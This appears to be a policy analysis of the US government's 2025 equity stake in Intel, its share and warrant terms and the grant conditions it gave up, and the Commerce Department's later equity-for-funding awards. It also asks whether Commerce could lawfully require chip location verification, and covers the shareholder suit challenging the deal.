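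## What did the government gain and give up in the Intel deal?

In August 2025 the government exchanged most of its conditions on Intel's grant for shares now worth up to $26 billion. The agreement has no term on governance features, and the shares give the government very little formal power to ask for one. The government's remaining contractual leverage over Intel comes mainly from the guardrails on China and the payments the government still owes under Secure Enclave, the defence chip programme.

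### What the government paid

The agreement is an exhibit to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 25, a notice that American companies file with the securities regulator after a major event. Lutnick, President Trump and Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, signed it. The government agreed to pay Intel the remaining $5.695 billion of its grant and $3.175 billion for Secure Enclave, both of which it had already awarded. In return, Intel agreed to issue 433.3 million new shares to the Commerce Department.

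| Payment | Amount | Shares | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the grant | $5,695.0 million | 274.583 million | $20.74 |
| Secure Enclave | $3,174.8 million | 158.740 million | $20.00 |
| Total | $8,869.8 million | 433.323 million | $20.47 |

The $20.47 share price that Intel announced is therefore an average of two prices. Project Blue's *US government acquires 9.9% stake in Intel* (2025) puts it about 20% below the market price. This fits with Trump's valuation of the shares at about $11 billion on the day of the deal, or $25.40 each. On these figures, the discount was worth a little over $2 billion.

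The stake's value has swung widely since then. The 433.3 million shares were worth about $61 billion at Intel's record close of $140.94 on June 22, 2026, and about $24 billion by November 6 (Phillips, 2026, *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone*). At midday on December 4, the shares were trading at $59.70 (International Business Times, 2026, *Intel Stock Falls More Than 5% as Chip Sell-Off Erases Thursday Gains*). At that price, the whole stake would be worth $25.9 billion, about $17 billion more than the government agreed to pay.

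These valuations include shares that the government may not own yet. It received 274.6 million shares when the deal closed on August 27, 2025, and those were worth $16.4 billion at the December price. It receives the rest only as it pays Intel for Secure Enclave.

The stake has also shrunk as a proportion of the company. Intel announced it as 9.9%, but the 433.3 million shares were about 8.6% of the 5.02 billion outstanding in March 2026. Intel had issued new shares to other investors in the meantime, including 214.8 million to Nvidia.

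### What Secure Enclave still requires

Intel holds the 158.7 million Secure Enclave shares in escrow for the Commerce Department. It releases one share for every $20 it receives in Secure Enclave payments, and the department cannot vote or sell a share until Intel releases it.

If the payment period ends before Intel has received the full amount, the department gets half of the remaining shares for nothing and Intel cancels the other half. If Intel had received only $2 billion by then, it would have released 100 million shares, leaving 58.7 million in escrow. Intel would lose the unpaid $1.17 billion and still have to hand over 29.4 million shares, worth about $1.75 billion at the December price. The rule applies whatever the reason for the shortfall, even if the government caused it.

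Intel now has more to lose than before the deal if it fails to meet the conditions of Secure Enclave. The share agreement left those conditions, and all of Intel's obligations under the programme, in force. Intel said it would continue to deliver "trusted and secure semiconductors" to the Defense Department. It also warned investors that the payments depend on conditions it might not meet, but its filings on the deal do not list those conditions.

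Like any large customer, a defence agency can ask for particular security features in the chips it buys. But a location check on a chip for the Pentagon would do nothing about AI chips smuggled to China. To get a feature into Intel's commercial products, the government would have to add a condition about chips it was not buying. Intel would presumably have to agree to the condition, since the government promised to make the payments on the programme's own terms.

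### The warrant on Intel's foundry

Intel also gave the Commerce Department a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price. It covers 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but the department can use it only if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51%. Intel could move the foundry into a subsidiary without triggering the warrant, as long as it kept its majority. The warrant expires in August 2030.

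If Intel sold most of the foundry, it would owe the department the difference between $20 a share and the average market price over the previous 15 trading days. The department would not have to pay $20 a share and then find a buyer. At an average of $59.70, the difference would be $39.70 a share, or about $9.5 billion in total. Intel could choose to pay in cash or by issuing about 160 million new shares.

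Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, described the stake as an incentive to keep control of the foundry, according to DealStreetAsia's *Intel received $5.7b from US government for 10% stake under Trump deal* (2025). The incentive is strong at today's price, but it would disappear if the shares fell below $20, because the warrant would then be worth nothing.

The warrant does not cover governance features, but it is the best model in the deal for a term that would. A similar warrant could allow the government to buy more shares if Intel sold AI chips above a certain performance level without a certified location check. It would remain in effect after the government had paid out all the money. It would be harder to draft, though, because finding out whether a location check is secure takes testing, while it is easy to tell whether Intel still owns 51% of its foundry. The penalty would also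 depend on Intel's share price, which has little to do with how much harm a missing feature might cause.

### How the government can vote

The government has no seat on Intel's board and no right to information beyond what other shareholders get. It must also vote its shares as the board recommends, with a few exceptions.

If a shareholder proposed that Intel build location verification into every AI accelerator it exports, and the board opposed the proposal, the Commerce Department would also have to vote against it unless an exception applied.

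Two of the exceptions let the department vote as it likes on anything that would breach the agreement or the warrant, or seriously impair Intel's ability to comply with them. But these documents require Intel to do things such as issue shares and help the government sell them, so Intel would not breach them by making a chip without a location check.

Another, broader exception covers votes "seeking to reject, disclaim, unwind, terminate or otherwise materially and adversely impact" Intel's relationship with the federal government. The department might argue that turning down a feature the president wanted would damage that relationship. That argument seems weak, because the wording concerns what a proposal seeks to do, and a proposal to add the feature would not seek to damage anything. The exception would fit better if shareholders voted on a proposal to stop Intel from working with the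 government on location verification. The department could then vote against the proposal even if the board favoured it. The exception might therefore help to protect a feature Intel had already agreed to, but it would not help much to obtain one.

Finally, the department never has to vote in a way that conflicts with the law. If Congress passed the Chip Security Act, this exception might free the department's vote on location verification, but Intel would have to obey the act anyway.

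Even an unrestricted vote would give the department little influence. At the annual meeting in May 2026, shareholders voted on a proposal for a report on the risks of Intel's exposure to China. The board recommended voting against it in Intel's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026), so the agreement obliged the department to do the same. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2026) gives only the totals, 94 million votes for the report and 3.1 billion against. If the department had owned all 433.3 million shares by then and voted for the report, support would have risen from about 3% to about 16%. Shareholder proposals are usually requests, so the board could have declined even if the proposal had passed.

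The department also could not easily put its own people on the board. Intel lets shareholders who have held at least 3% of the company for three years nominate candidates for up to a fifth of the seats. The department could qualify in August 2028, but it would have to vote against its own candidates unless the board recommended them.

Since August 2026 the department has been allowed to sell its shares, but only in offerings spread across many investors or in government auctions. It could threaten to push the price down by selling a large number at once, but it would lose money itself if it did.

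The amendment clause may be the most useful one for a governance feature. Changes normally need both parties' signatures, but the department can change the agreement on its own as needed to comply with a new federal statute. If Congress required location verification from every AI chip company in which the government owned shares, and told the department to put that requirement in its share agreements, the department would not need Intel's consent. The Chip Security Act would not have this effect, because it works through export rules.

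Officials can also influence Intel without a contract. Intel warned investors that the government's shares, combined with its power over the laws and regulations affecting the company, could limit Intel's future deals. A Commerce Secretary could ask Tan for a location check, and Tan might find it hard to refuse. But the department could have made the same request before it owned any shares, when it could also have withheld $5.7 billion of Intel's grant.

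### What happened to the grant conditions

The department gave up that money and most of the grant's conditions on the day the deal closed. The changes are in an amendment to the grant contract, which Intel attached to another *Form 8-K* (2025) on August 29. Intel had originally announced that the deal would eliminate the clawback and profit-sharing terms on the $2.2 billion it had already received. The amendment ended profit sharing but kept several of the clawbacks.

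| Subject | Before the deal | After the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid grant money | Department could withhold $5.7 billion | Nothing left to withhold |
| Expansion or joint research in China | Clawback of up to the full award | Same |
| Finishing factories | Clawback in stages if Intel was late | Intel meets the test by having spent $7.865 billion |
| Profits | Government share of high returns, except in Oregon | No profit sharing, but government owns shares |
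| Buybacks and dividends | Limits for five years | Ban only on using CHIPS Act money |
| Security plans, audits and reports | Breach could stop payments | Removed from the grant contract |
| Export control violations | Serious breach counted as a default | No longer listed as a default |
| Sale of the foundry | No warrant | Warrant if Intel's ownership falls below 51% |
| Secure Enclave | Payments on the programme's terms | Same terms, and Intel can also lose shares |

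The China guardrails are the strongest of the surviving conditions. Intel has now received the whole grant, so a forbidden expansion could cost it about $7.8 billion, more than at any time before the deal.

Some of the other surviving terms are much weaker than they look. The amendment kept the clawback for failing to complete a project, but completion no longer requires Intel to finish its factories. A project now counts as complete once Intel's eligible spending across all its projects reaches the maximum award of $7.865 billion. Intel certified that it had already spent that much, so it passed the test without having to finish another factory. It can also move grant money between sites, up to $3 billion per project. For example, it could move the $1.5 billion meant for Ohio to New Mexico.

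The same definition weakens Intel's commitments to invest in workers and the local community, which still apply but only until its projects are complete. Under the new definition, the projects already seem to be complete. The definition may also shorten the contract's ban on certain joint research with foreign entities of concern, a guardrail that was to last until five years after a project's completion. If this period follows the new definition, the ban could end in 2030, possibly before Intel has finished building in Ohio.

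The losses most relevant to chip governance are among the security terms. The amendment deleted the whole annex of programme requirements and did not keep Intel's plan against counterfeit chips as a condition of the grant. Officials might have tried to build on that plan by asking for a secure identity in every chip.

Because of the change to export controls, Intel would now face only the ordinary penalties if it ignored a future export rule on location verification.

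### Was it a good bargain?

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, wrote to Lutnick that the government had handed Intel billions of dollars "with no meaningful strings attached". In the letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she objected to the loss of the terms on buybacks, childcare, profit sharing and construction milestones, and asked why the government had given up its right to vote independently of the board. Warren had previously supported government shareholdings. In 2022 she co-sponsored an amendment with Senator Bernie Sanders that would have required the department to take shares, warrants or senior debt in exchange for CHIPS Act money. She objected this time because the administration had taken shares without using them to influence Intel.

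The administration defended the deal as a better return on money the government had already promised. Lutnick told CNBC that week, "We should get an equity stake for our money" (Fortune, 2025). A White House spokesperson called the deal "the best bargain for the American taxpayer" (Modern Diplomacy, *How Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Won Trump’s Backing*, 2025).

As an investment, the deal has gone well so far. The shares are now worth nearly three times what the government paid, though Warren called the deal extremely risky. The profit-sharing terms would probably have earned much less. They would have paid at most 75% of the grants for Arizona, Ohio and New Mexico, or about $4.5 billion, and only if those factories did unusually well. Trump exaggerated the gain in July 2026 when he said the government had made 60 or 70 billion dollars. Even at the shares' record price in June, the paper profit was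 about $52 billion. Most of that profit has since disappeared, and the government will not know its real return until it sells.

Warren has the better argument about conditions, although she went too far when she wrote that the government had asked for nothing in return. The government got the shares and the warrant, and it kept the guardrails. But a higher share price does not help the department influence what Intel puts in its chips, because the department had the same restricted vote at $140 a share as at $20.

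The department could have taken the shares and kept more of the conditions. Intel's lawyers, who are defending the board against a shareholder suit, argue that the board negotiated better terms, including the immediate release of the grants (Stan 2026, *‘Rejection will have consequences’*). If so, Intel valued getting the money early, and the department might have asked for a commitment on location verification in exchange. That commitment would have had modest value because Intel sells few AI accelerators, but the department is unlikely to have as much bargaining power over the company again.

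## How has the government used equity since the Intel deal?

The Commerce Department first took shares in Intel and now routinely takes them in companies that receive CHIPS research money. It plans to do the same with a start-up that is designing a new kind of AI processor. Officials have also been finding customers for Intel's factories, a much more active role than the share agreement gives them. They are known to have asked for customers, American manufacturing and a financial return, but not for a governance feature.

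### How shares became a standard term

In August 2025 the department took back research money from Natcast, $7.4 billion according to LexBlog, and decided to hand out such money itself. On September 24 its CHIPS research office, part of NIST, invited proposals. NIST (2025) warned applicants in the funding notice that they might have to give the department shares, warrants, licences to their intellectual property or a cut of their revenue. The law firm Covington's summary, *U.S. Department of Commerce Opens New Funding Opportunity for Semiconductor R&D* (2025), calls this a departure from earlier CHIPS programmes. Some factory grants had included profit sharing, but the government had not asked those companies for ownership.

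The notice allowed the department to ask for nothing in return for an award. By May 2026, however, the department was announcing awards in groups and requiring a "minority, non-controlling equity stake" in every company it funded.

The office went further in April 2026, when an amended notice, NIST's *CHIPS Research and Development Office Broad Agency Announcement* (2026), added an Investment Fund that can buy a stake in a company without funding a particular research project. The office decides which applicants to consider for the fund, and one of its criteria is how likely the government is to make a profit.

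### Letters of intent and final awards

Many of the larger sums in the news come from letters of intent, which are non-binding agreements on the planned terms of an award. The department still has to review the company and sign a final contract.

| Recipients | Letters of intent | Final awards |
|---|---|---|
| xLight | December 2025, up to $150 million | June 2026, $150 million |
| Nine quantum computing companies | May 2026, $2.013 billion | September to November 2026, up to $913 million for seven of the companies |
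| Seven companies in computing hardware | July 2026, up to $874 million | Subject to further review when announced |

xLight is building a laser to serve as a light source for the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. When NIST announced the letter of intent, the planned exchange was $150 million of public money for $150 million of equity. That could make the government xLight's largest shareholder, as Bowden (2025), in *Semiconductor Company xLight to Receive $150M in Federal Incentives*, noted. The two sides signed the final award six months later, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026).

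The quantum group is the largest. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 9 Companies* lists $1 billion for IBM and $375 million for GlobalFoundries to set up quantum chip foundries, and up to $100 million each for seven companies developing quantum computers. On September 8, 2026, the department signed final awards with GlobalFoundries, Rigetti, D-Wave, PsiQuantum and Quantinuum. *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that the government was taking ownership in return. The department announced two more final awards in November, up to $100 million for Atom Computing (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Atom Computing*, 2026) and up to $38 million for Diraq (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq*, 2026).

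GlobalFoundries has two separate deals. The final award it signed in September is for the quantum foundry, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with GlobalFoundries* (2026). The July letter of intent offers it up to another $300 million for optical connections right next to AI processors.

The department has also signed final research awards outside these groups. SandboxAQ, which uses AI to develop new materials, got $500 million in June. Its tasks include work on magnets without rare earths (Jamison, 2026, *SandboxAQ Wins $500M CHIPS Award for Semiconductor R&D*). Four makers of power chips and related materials got up to $389 million in October, according to Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026). With xLight and the seven quantum companies, final research awards since June total up to $1.95 billion, less than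 a quarter of what the government agreed to pay Intel.

It is less clear that the government now routinely takes shares in return for factory grants. In July 2026, for example, Bosch signed a direct funding agreement for up to $225 million towards a plant in California (Smith 2026, *Commerce Signs $225M CHIPS Funding Deal With Bosch for Silicon Carbide Plant*).

### What the computing companies would deliver

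The July group matters most for chip governance because its members work on AI hardware. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies* lists a technical task for each company.

| Company | Up to | Task |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | $300 million | Optical connections beside AI processors |
| Kepler | $245 million | A new class of fast memory for AI |
| Multibeam | $140 million | Packaging technology to stack and connect chips |
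| Extropic | $75 million | A new kind of processor |
| Thintronics | $50 million | Insulating material for chip packages and wiring |
| OBSIDIA | $34 million | Systems to detect counterfeit and malicious components |
| Aeluma | $30 million | Base material for optical parts |

Extropic is the clearest case of an AI chip designer. Its "thermodynamic sampling unit" uses the random effects of heat in ordinary transistors to draw samples from a probability distribution that the user programs. A conventional chip needs a lot of arithmetic to produce such samples. The technology could use far less energy than today's AI chips on some tasks, according to Electronics360's *Memory, optics, packaging* (2026), but it is still in development.

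The department would have a contract with Extropic, which designs the chip, and would not have to go through a foundry. It would also be negotiating while the design could still change, when adding a secure key or a location check would be cheapest. The announcement mentions no such feature. Even if Extropic agreed to one, the immediate effect would be small, since nearly all the AI chips that smugglers want come from other designers.

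Kepler also develops chip technology, but its product is memory, and a location check or usage limit would most naturally go in the processor and its firmware. A condition on Kepler would therefore do little unless the processor's designer cooperated.

OBSIDIA has the task closest to chip governance. It would develop ways to identify fake or malicious components without damaging them, and so establish where they came from. Electronics360 describes this as cybersecurity technology for AI and supply chains. An inspector might use it to check that a server's chips are genuine, or that nobody has replaced a security component. But the inspector would need access to the part. The technology would not locate a chip that had disappeared into a data centre abroad, or limit what its owner could do with it.

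### What the funding notice asks for

The open funding notice covers topics from lithography and memory to medical implants. Two of them are close to governance features: "metrology for security and supply chain verification", which means measurement methods for checking that parts are genuine and secure, and "provenance and security standards". NIST does not mention location verification, remote attestation or usage limits.

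The lists are only examples, however, so a company could propose a location check that resists tampering. It would first submit a short white paper. If the office invited a full proposal, it would give the most weight to the project's contribution to economic and national security, in line with the administration's published strategies. One of those strategies, the AI Action Plan, recommended exploring location verification, so the applicant would have a decent argument.

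The commercial requirements would be harder to meet. NIST wants project budgets of at least $10 million, evidence of demand for the product and a suitable return on investment. Buyers of AI chips have little reason to pay extra for a feature that lets someone else check on them. That would change if the Chip Security Act passed and the Commerce Department required location verification, because designers would need a secure product to sell abroad.

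The contracts could give the department some leverage over a recipient. Each one is an "other transaction agreement", a type of contract whose terms the two sides negotiate case by case. For a project in several phases, the department commits money only to the first phase, and later payments depend on performance. Suppose a chip designer had a $75 million project in three equal phases, and its contract required a prototype with a working location check by the end of the first phase. If the designer left out the check, the department could withhold the $50 million for the other two phases.

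A licence to the designer's intellectual property could be more useful than shares. If the check worked, a broad enough licence might let the government offer the design to other chip companies, a right that shares in the designer would not give it. NIST lists licences among the returns it may ask for, although its stated purpose in asking for returns is to earn money for the government.

### Finding customers for Intel

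Intel's foundry needs customers, which is a more basic problem than governance. The foundry lost $10.4 billion in the four quarters before July 2026. A July 10 Wall Street Journal article, *The White House Made Fixing Intel Its Pet Project. It's Working*, described how closely officials had become involved in the company.

Cult of Mac, citing the Journal, reports that Tan visits Washington about once a month to meet Commerce Department officials and regularly discusses Intel's customers with Lutnick by phone. Bill Frauenhofer, who runs the department's chip investments, gets a quarterly briefing from Intel's finance chief. His staff also meet Intel executives in Washington and at the company's headquarters in California. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reports that officials are following Intel's progress on new manufacturing technology and pressing it to expand its advanced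 packaging in New Mexico.

This is hard to reconcile with a passive stake that carries no board seat and no special right to information. The briefings alone would not be very unusual, because large investors often meet a company's managers, but an ordinary investor cannot offer Intel's potential customers tariff relief.

The department seems to have presented this kind of help as a reason to accept the share deal. In August 2025 one of its lawyers, David Shapiro, told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to Intel's notes of the call. He accepted that the board could say no, but said Intel should consider what the government's goodwill was worth, for example in dealing with customers. Stan's description of the notes is based on WIRED's report about a shareholder suit over the deal. A judge is due to hear the suit on December 10,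 2026. The board's minutes record that the government's economic terms were "not, in their current form, attractive to the company". The directors approved the deal two days later.

### Did the pressure produce the Apple deal?

Apple is the best-documented case of officials asking a company to use Intel. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, went to Washington in August 2025 to argue against a planned 100% tariff on imported chips. During the talks, Trump and Lutnick urged him to have Intel make some of Apple's chips, according to MacRumors' *Apple Agreed to Intel Chips Amid White House Tariff Talks* (2026), which summarises the Journal's account. Apple got an exemption after promising to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States, although it had already planned many of those investments.

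On June 18, 2026, Trump announced that Apple had agreed to work with Intel on designing and making chips in America (Mion 2026, *Apple to work with Intel on US chip design and production*). The announcement surprised some Intel executives, according to a person quoted in Semafor's *Intel, Apple were in talks for months about chip deal*.

Apple moved towards what officials wanted after they made the request, but that does not show that the request caused the deal. The Journal reported in May that the companies had reached a preliminary agreement after more than a year of negotiations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Trump Personally Brokered the Apple-Intel Deal* (2026). If that is right, the talks began by about May 2025, about three months before Cook's tariff meetings. Apple also had commercial reasons to want a second foundry. It depended heavily on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, and Cook had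 warned that some Macs could be in short supply for months.

Intel's technology may also have influenced Apple's decision. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Journal that Intel was gaining technical credibility with each new customer and manufacturing process. The pressure could still have sped up Apple's decision, or settled it if it was close. Nobody outside the talks can tell whether it did, and no published account shows that Apple's tariff exemption depended on using Intel.

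Trump and Lutnick made their request to Cook before the government bought its stake in Intel. Their leverage over Apple was the tariff, which they could have used without owning any Intel shares.

### Nvidia's $5 billion

In September 2025, Nvidia announced that it would invest $5 billion in Intel and buy custom data centre processors from it. Nvidia paid about $23.28 a share, nearly $3 more than the government had.

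The evidence that officials brought about the Nvidia deal is thinner than for Apple. Wallstreetcn's summary of the Journal article names Nvidia among the companies under pressure but describes no specific request to it. When Huang announced the deal, he said that the Trump administration had not been involved and that the companies' engineers had been working on it for almost a year. He had an obvious interest in presenting it as a business decision, but a year of engineering work would have begun well before the government's deal for Intel shares.

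SoftBank announced its $2 billion investment in Intel on August 18, 2025, four days before Trump announced the government's stake, although Wallstreetcn presents the investment as following the government's lead. SoftBank may still have expected a deal, because news of the government's talks with Intel had already leaked.

Intel executives told the Journal that they would have had to cut capital spending sharply without the money from Nvidia, SoftBank and the government's share deal.

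Nvidia agreed to buy processors that Intel would build for it to work alongside Nvidia's own chips, but the agreement did not move production of Nvidia's AI chips to Intel. In April 2026, SpaceX announced that Intel would join its Terafab project and help design, make and package very high-performance chips, which could bring Intel closer to AI chip production. The available accounts do not show what part, if any, officials played in that decision.

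### What officials have asked for

The government's most consistent request is for money. Raw Story's *Insider reveals 'in cash' demand behind Trump's chipmaker 'extortion' deals* (2026) reports that a former Commerce Department official told WIRED the administration wants companies to give back to the government "in cash". 凤凰网's *特朗普政府被曝施压英特尔交出股权，美国未付费获得10%股份* (2026) reports that the same official said older measures of success, such as jobs and American competitiveness, no longer counted. This is one person's view, and it doesn't describe the whole policy, because officials who press Intel to expand in New Mexico clearly care about where chips are made.

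The government has also asked Nvidia for money without using equity. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told members of Congress that Trump first wanted 50% of the proceeds from sales of the H200, a powerful AI chip, to China. Huang offered 15%, and they settled on 25%, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*. Trump had leverage because Nvidia needed an export licence to ship the chips.

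In November 2026, Trump also called for Nvidia to reinstate Huang, who had resigned after reports of affairs, including one with a woman whom US officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. The board reinstated him within hours. Trump then urged Nvidia to continue its internal investigation into its compliance with export controls (Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Of all these requests, this one comes closest to the purpose of location verification, but he was asking for an investigation, not a change to the chips.

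Officials may have asked for a governance feature in private. Tan's monthly visits would give them plenty of opportunities, and their request to Cook stayed out of the press for eleven months. But the department could also have asked openly in its funding notice and in the announcements for each group of companies, and it asked for shares there instead.

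## Could Commerce lawfully make a governance feature a condition of funding?

The Commerce Department could probably make a governance feature a condition of a new CHIPS award, most easily a research award. It could not add that condition to a signed contract without the company's consent, and its shares give it no legal power to demand the feature. An Intel shareholder is asking a federal court to cancel the government's stake in the company, arguing that Congress never authorised it.

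### What researchers have proposed

No think tank seems to have published a proposal to make a governance feature a condition of a CHIPS manufacturing grant, not even RAND or the Institute for Progress, which both work on AI hardware. CNAS came closest when it recommended that the National Semiconductor Technology Center help pay for research on these features. But a company that did not want a location check in its chips could have declined that money.

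Lawyers have hardly discussed whether Commerce can demand a location check, though they have argued a good deal about whether it can demand shares. This may be because most people who write about chip governance have looked to export rules, which apply to Nvidia and AMD directly.

### What the CHIPS Act allows

The department's broadest power comes from the U.S. Code section *Additional authorities*, which lets the Commerce Secretary enter into contracts, grants and "other transactions" on whatever terms the Secretary considers appropriate. This power covers both factory grants and research agreements.

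For factory grants, the Secretary must also find that a project is in the economic and national security interests of the United States, and must notify Congress at least 15 days before committing more than $10 million, according to the text on GovInfo. Congress told the department to prioritize projects that fill gaps in the American supply chain and provide a secure supply of chips.

The national security finding is a better basis for governance features than the eligibility rule on counterfeiting, because keeping advanced chips away from the Chinese military is plainly a security interest. The eligibility rule requires a chipmaker to have policies to combat the "cloning, counterfeiting, and relabeling" of chips, according to the version on FindLaw, but a genuine Nvidia chip smuggled into China is not a counterfeit. However, the national security finding concerns the project, which is normally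 a factory, and not what each chip does after it leaves.

The legal basis is firmer for research. Congress told the National Semiconductor Technology Center to emphasise four technical areas, including security measurement, which the department's funding notice already covers. A contract to develop a tamper-resistant location check would fit easily within that area, and might fit better than some of the department's recent awards. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the department had not publicly explained how its new research awards served the programmes Congress created (*Semiconductors*, 2026).

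The research budget also has more uncommitted money. By mid-July 2026 the department had awarded about $31.7 billion of the $35.5 billion available for factory projects, leaving less than $4 billion for new awards with new conditions. It had spent only about $507 million of the $11 billion for research, after cancelling $7.8 billion of earlier awards. It has committed more since then, but it still has the most room to set new terms in research.

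### New awards, signed contracts and shares

A new award is the simplest case. The department states its terms, and a company that dislikes them can walk away. The department has recently used this freedom to ask for equity, a much bigger demand than a location check. Between August 2025 and mid-July 2026 it made manufacturing awards to five companies, and GAO reports that three of them gave it equity. USA Rare Earth, which makes magnets, gave equity valued at $277 million for a grant of the same size, and warrants valued at about $302 million for a $1.3 billion loan. The department had not considered equity when it set the size of earlier awards, and Congress had not changed the law in the meantime.

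Once a contract is signed, Commerce needs the company's agreement to change it. It has had little trouble getting agreement, and fourteen companies accepted amendments between January 2025 and April 2026. Most of the changes were small, and some removed childcare requirements, which the companies probably welcomed. One company got two more years to finish two projects while it added a third elsewhere.

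That extension suggests that the most realistic way to add a governance feature to an existing award is for the department to offer more time in exchange for a location check. Chip factories often run late. As of April 2026 the department had paid out $13.1 billion of $31.2 billion in grants, so it still had about $18 billion to pay and many deadlines left to negotiate.

If a company had already earned a payment, Commerce could not safely withhold it until the company agreed to the feature. Doing so would breach the contract, and the company could sue for the money. But a company with a half-built factory might prefer to give in, since a lawsuit against the government can take years.

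Research contracts have offered less protection. When the department took back Natcast's money, it said the nonprofit had been set up in violation of federal law and its agreement was therefore void. In December 2025, the department ended a $285 million award to the nonprofit Semiconductor Research Corporation "for convenience", because the award did not match the administration's priorities. A company whose contract allows this kind of termination would find it hard to refuse a new condition.

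Shares give the department the weakest legal position. Under the agreement with Intel it must normally vote as the board recommends, so it can only ask for a feature. Intel's directors would then have to decide whether the feature was good for the company, because they owe their duties to Intel and all of its shareholders. The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' legal liability, points out that when a regulator is also a large shareholder, other investors may accuse directors of trying to please the regulator at the company's expense. Directors who agreed to a location check would have a decent defence if they expected export rules to require one soon, but a weaker one if the minutes gave no reason except the Commerce Secretary's request.

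### The case against the Intel deal

Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, has already made that accusation about the share deal itself. In November 2025 he demanded internal records from Intel. The company first refused, then gave him some board minutes and directors' questionnaires on condition that he keep them confidential. On March 5, 2026, he sued in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law.

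It is mostly a derivative suit, meaning that Paisner is suing on Intel's behalf and most of any damages would go to the company. The defendants are Intel's twelve directors, Lutnick and the Commerce Department. Paisner (2026), in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, makes four claims:

- The directors breached their duties by approving the deal without understanding its legal basis or considering alternatives.
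- They wasted Intel's assets by giving away shares for money the company was already due.
- The deal is void because no law allows the department to own Intel shares.
- The voting agreement diluted other shareholders' votes and handed the government's votes to the board.

He wants the court to cancel the shares and the warrant, and to order the directors to pay damages.

The third claim matters most for the government's leverage. Paisner argues that the CHIPS Act provides for grants and loan guarantees, that neither it nor any other law mentions taking shares in a company like Intel, and that only Congress can make the government a part-owner of a public company. On this view, a fair price would not make the deal lawful. Intel had warned investors that a court or a later administration might find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable".

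The claim that Intel got nothing for its shares is weaker. Paisner can point to Trump's boast that he "paid zero" for them, and to Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, who called the grant contract "ironclad" in December 2024. By the end of June 2025, Intel had also earned $850 million that the department had not yet paid, so for that money the government gave Intel only earlier payment. But the other $4.8 billion or so of the grant depended on milestones, and the deal removed them. Getting that money early, with no obligation to finish particular factories, was worth something to a company with heavy losses.

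Paisner also attacks the advice the board received. The board's law firm, Skadden, had promised the administration $100 million of free legal work in March 2025, some of it for the Commerce Department, and then advised Intel on a deal with the same department. He says the directors never discussed this conflict.

### How officials pressed the board

The pressure on Intel began before anyone mentioned shares. By March 2025 the administration had paused the rest of Intel's grant so it could renegotiate, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). On August 5, Arkansas Republican Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Intel's chairman about CEO Lip-Bu Tan's investments in Chinese companies, some with reported links to the Chinese military. Two days later Trump called for Tan to resign immediately.

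Tan went to the White House on August 11. Trump later said that he had asked for 10% of Intel and that Tan had said he would consider it. In another account, Trump said Tan "walked in wanting to keep his job" and ended up giving the country $10 billion. The board met on August 14 and 20, and approved the deal when it met again on August 22.

The public copy of Paisner's complaint blacks out most of what happened at those meetings. In November 2026, WIRED reported on newly unredacted documents from the case, including notes of David Shapiro's call to Zinsner. Shapiro, the Commerce lawyer who said the offer was not a negotiation, also told Zinsner that the president expected to announce a deal on those terms that Friday. According to the summary the directors received, he warned that "rejection will have consequences" he could not predict (Rosciglione (2026), in *Trump Team's Secret Ultimatum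 Exposed in Court*).

Scott Lincicome, a vice president at the Cato Institute, told WIRED that this was "straight-up coercion". Intel's lawyers reject that description and say the board negotiated better terms. Both could be partly right, since a board can win some improvements to an offer it feels unable to refuse. The documents help Paisner's claims against the directors much more than his claim that the shares are illegal, because pressure on Intel does not change what the CHIPS Act permits. If Congress gave the department no power to take shares, the deal would be unauthorised even if Intel had suggested it.

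Shapiro's call also shows how a demand for a governance feature might work. Officials who could get the board to approve, within days, terms it disliked could probably have got a promise about location verification too. But a promise obtained that way would be open to the same kind of lawsuit.

### The dispute about legal authority

On April 10 the Commerce Department moved the case to the federal district court in Delaware (Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026)), where it is now before Judge Richard Andrews. On May 21 Intel's side and the department each asked him to dismiss it (docket in Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026)).

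The Justice Department, which represents Commerce, argues that the CHIPS Act expressly allows the arrangement, according to TechSpot, citing the legal newspaper Daily Journal. The clause most likely to support this is the one about terms that the Secretary considers appropriate. The reasoning would be that because the Secretary may refuse a grant, he may also ask for shares in return for one. James Tierney, a law professor at Chicago-Kent, calls this "a leap from spending to investment power" in *Intel and the New State Capitalism* (2025). He notes that Congress did not adopt the 2022 amendment by Senators Sanders and Warren on taking equity. That is only modest evidence against Commerce's authority, because the amendment would have made equity compulsory, and Congress may have wanted to leave the choice to Commerce.

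Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who helped write the CHIPS Act, says it was not meant for stakes like these. Consilium Law, a legal blog, discusses his objection in connection with USA Rare Earth, where the department bought newly issued shares, relying on its power to make "other transactions". Young's opinion matters politically, but judges usually give little weight to what a legislator says about a law after it has passed.

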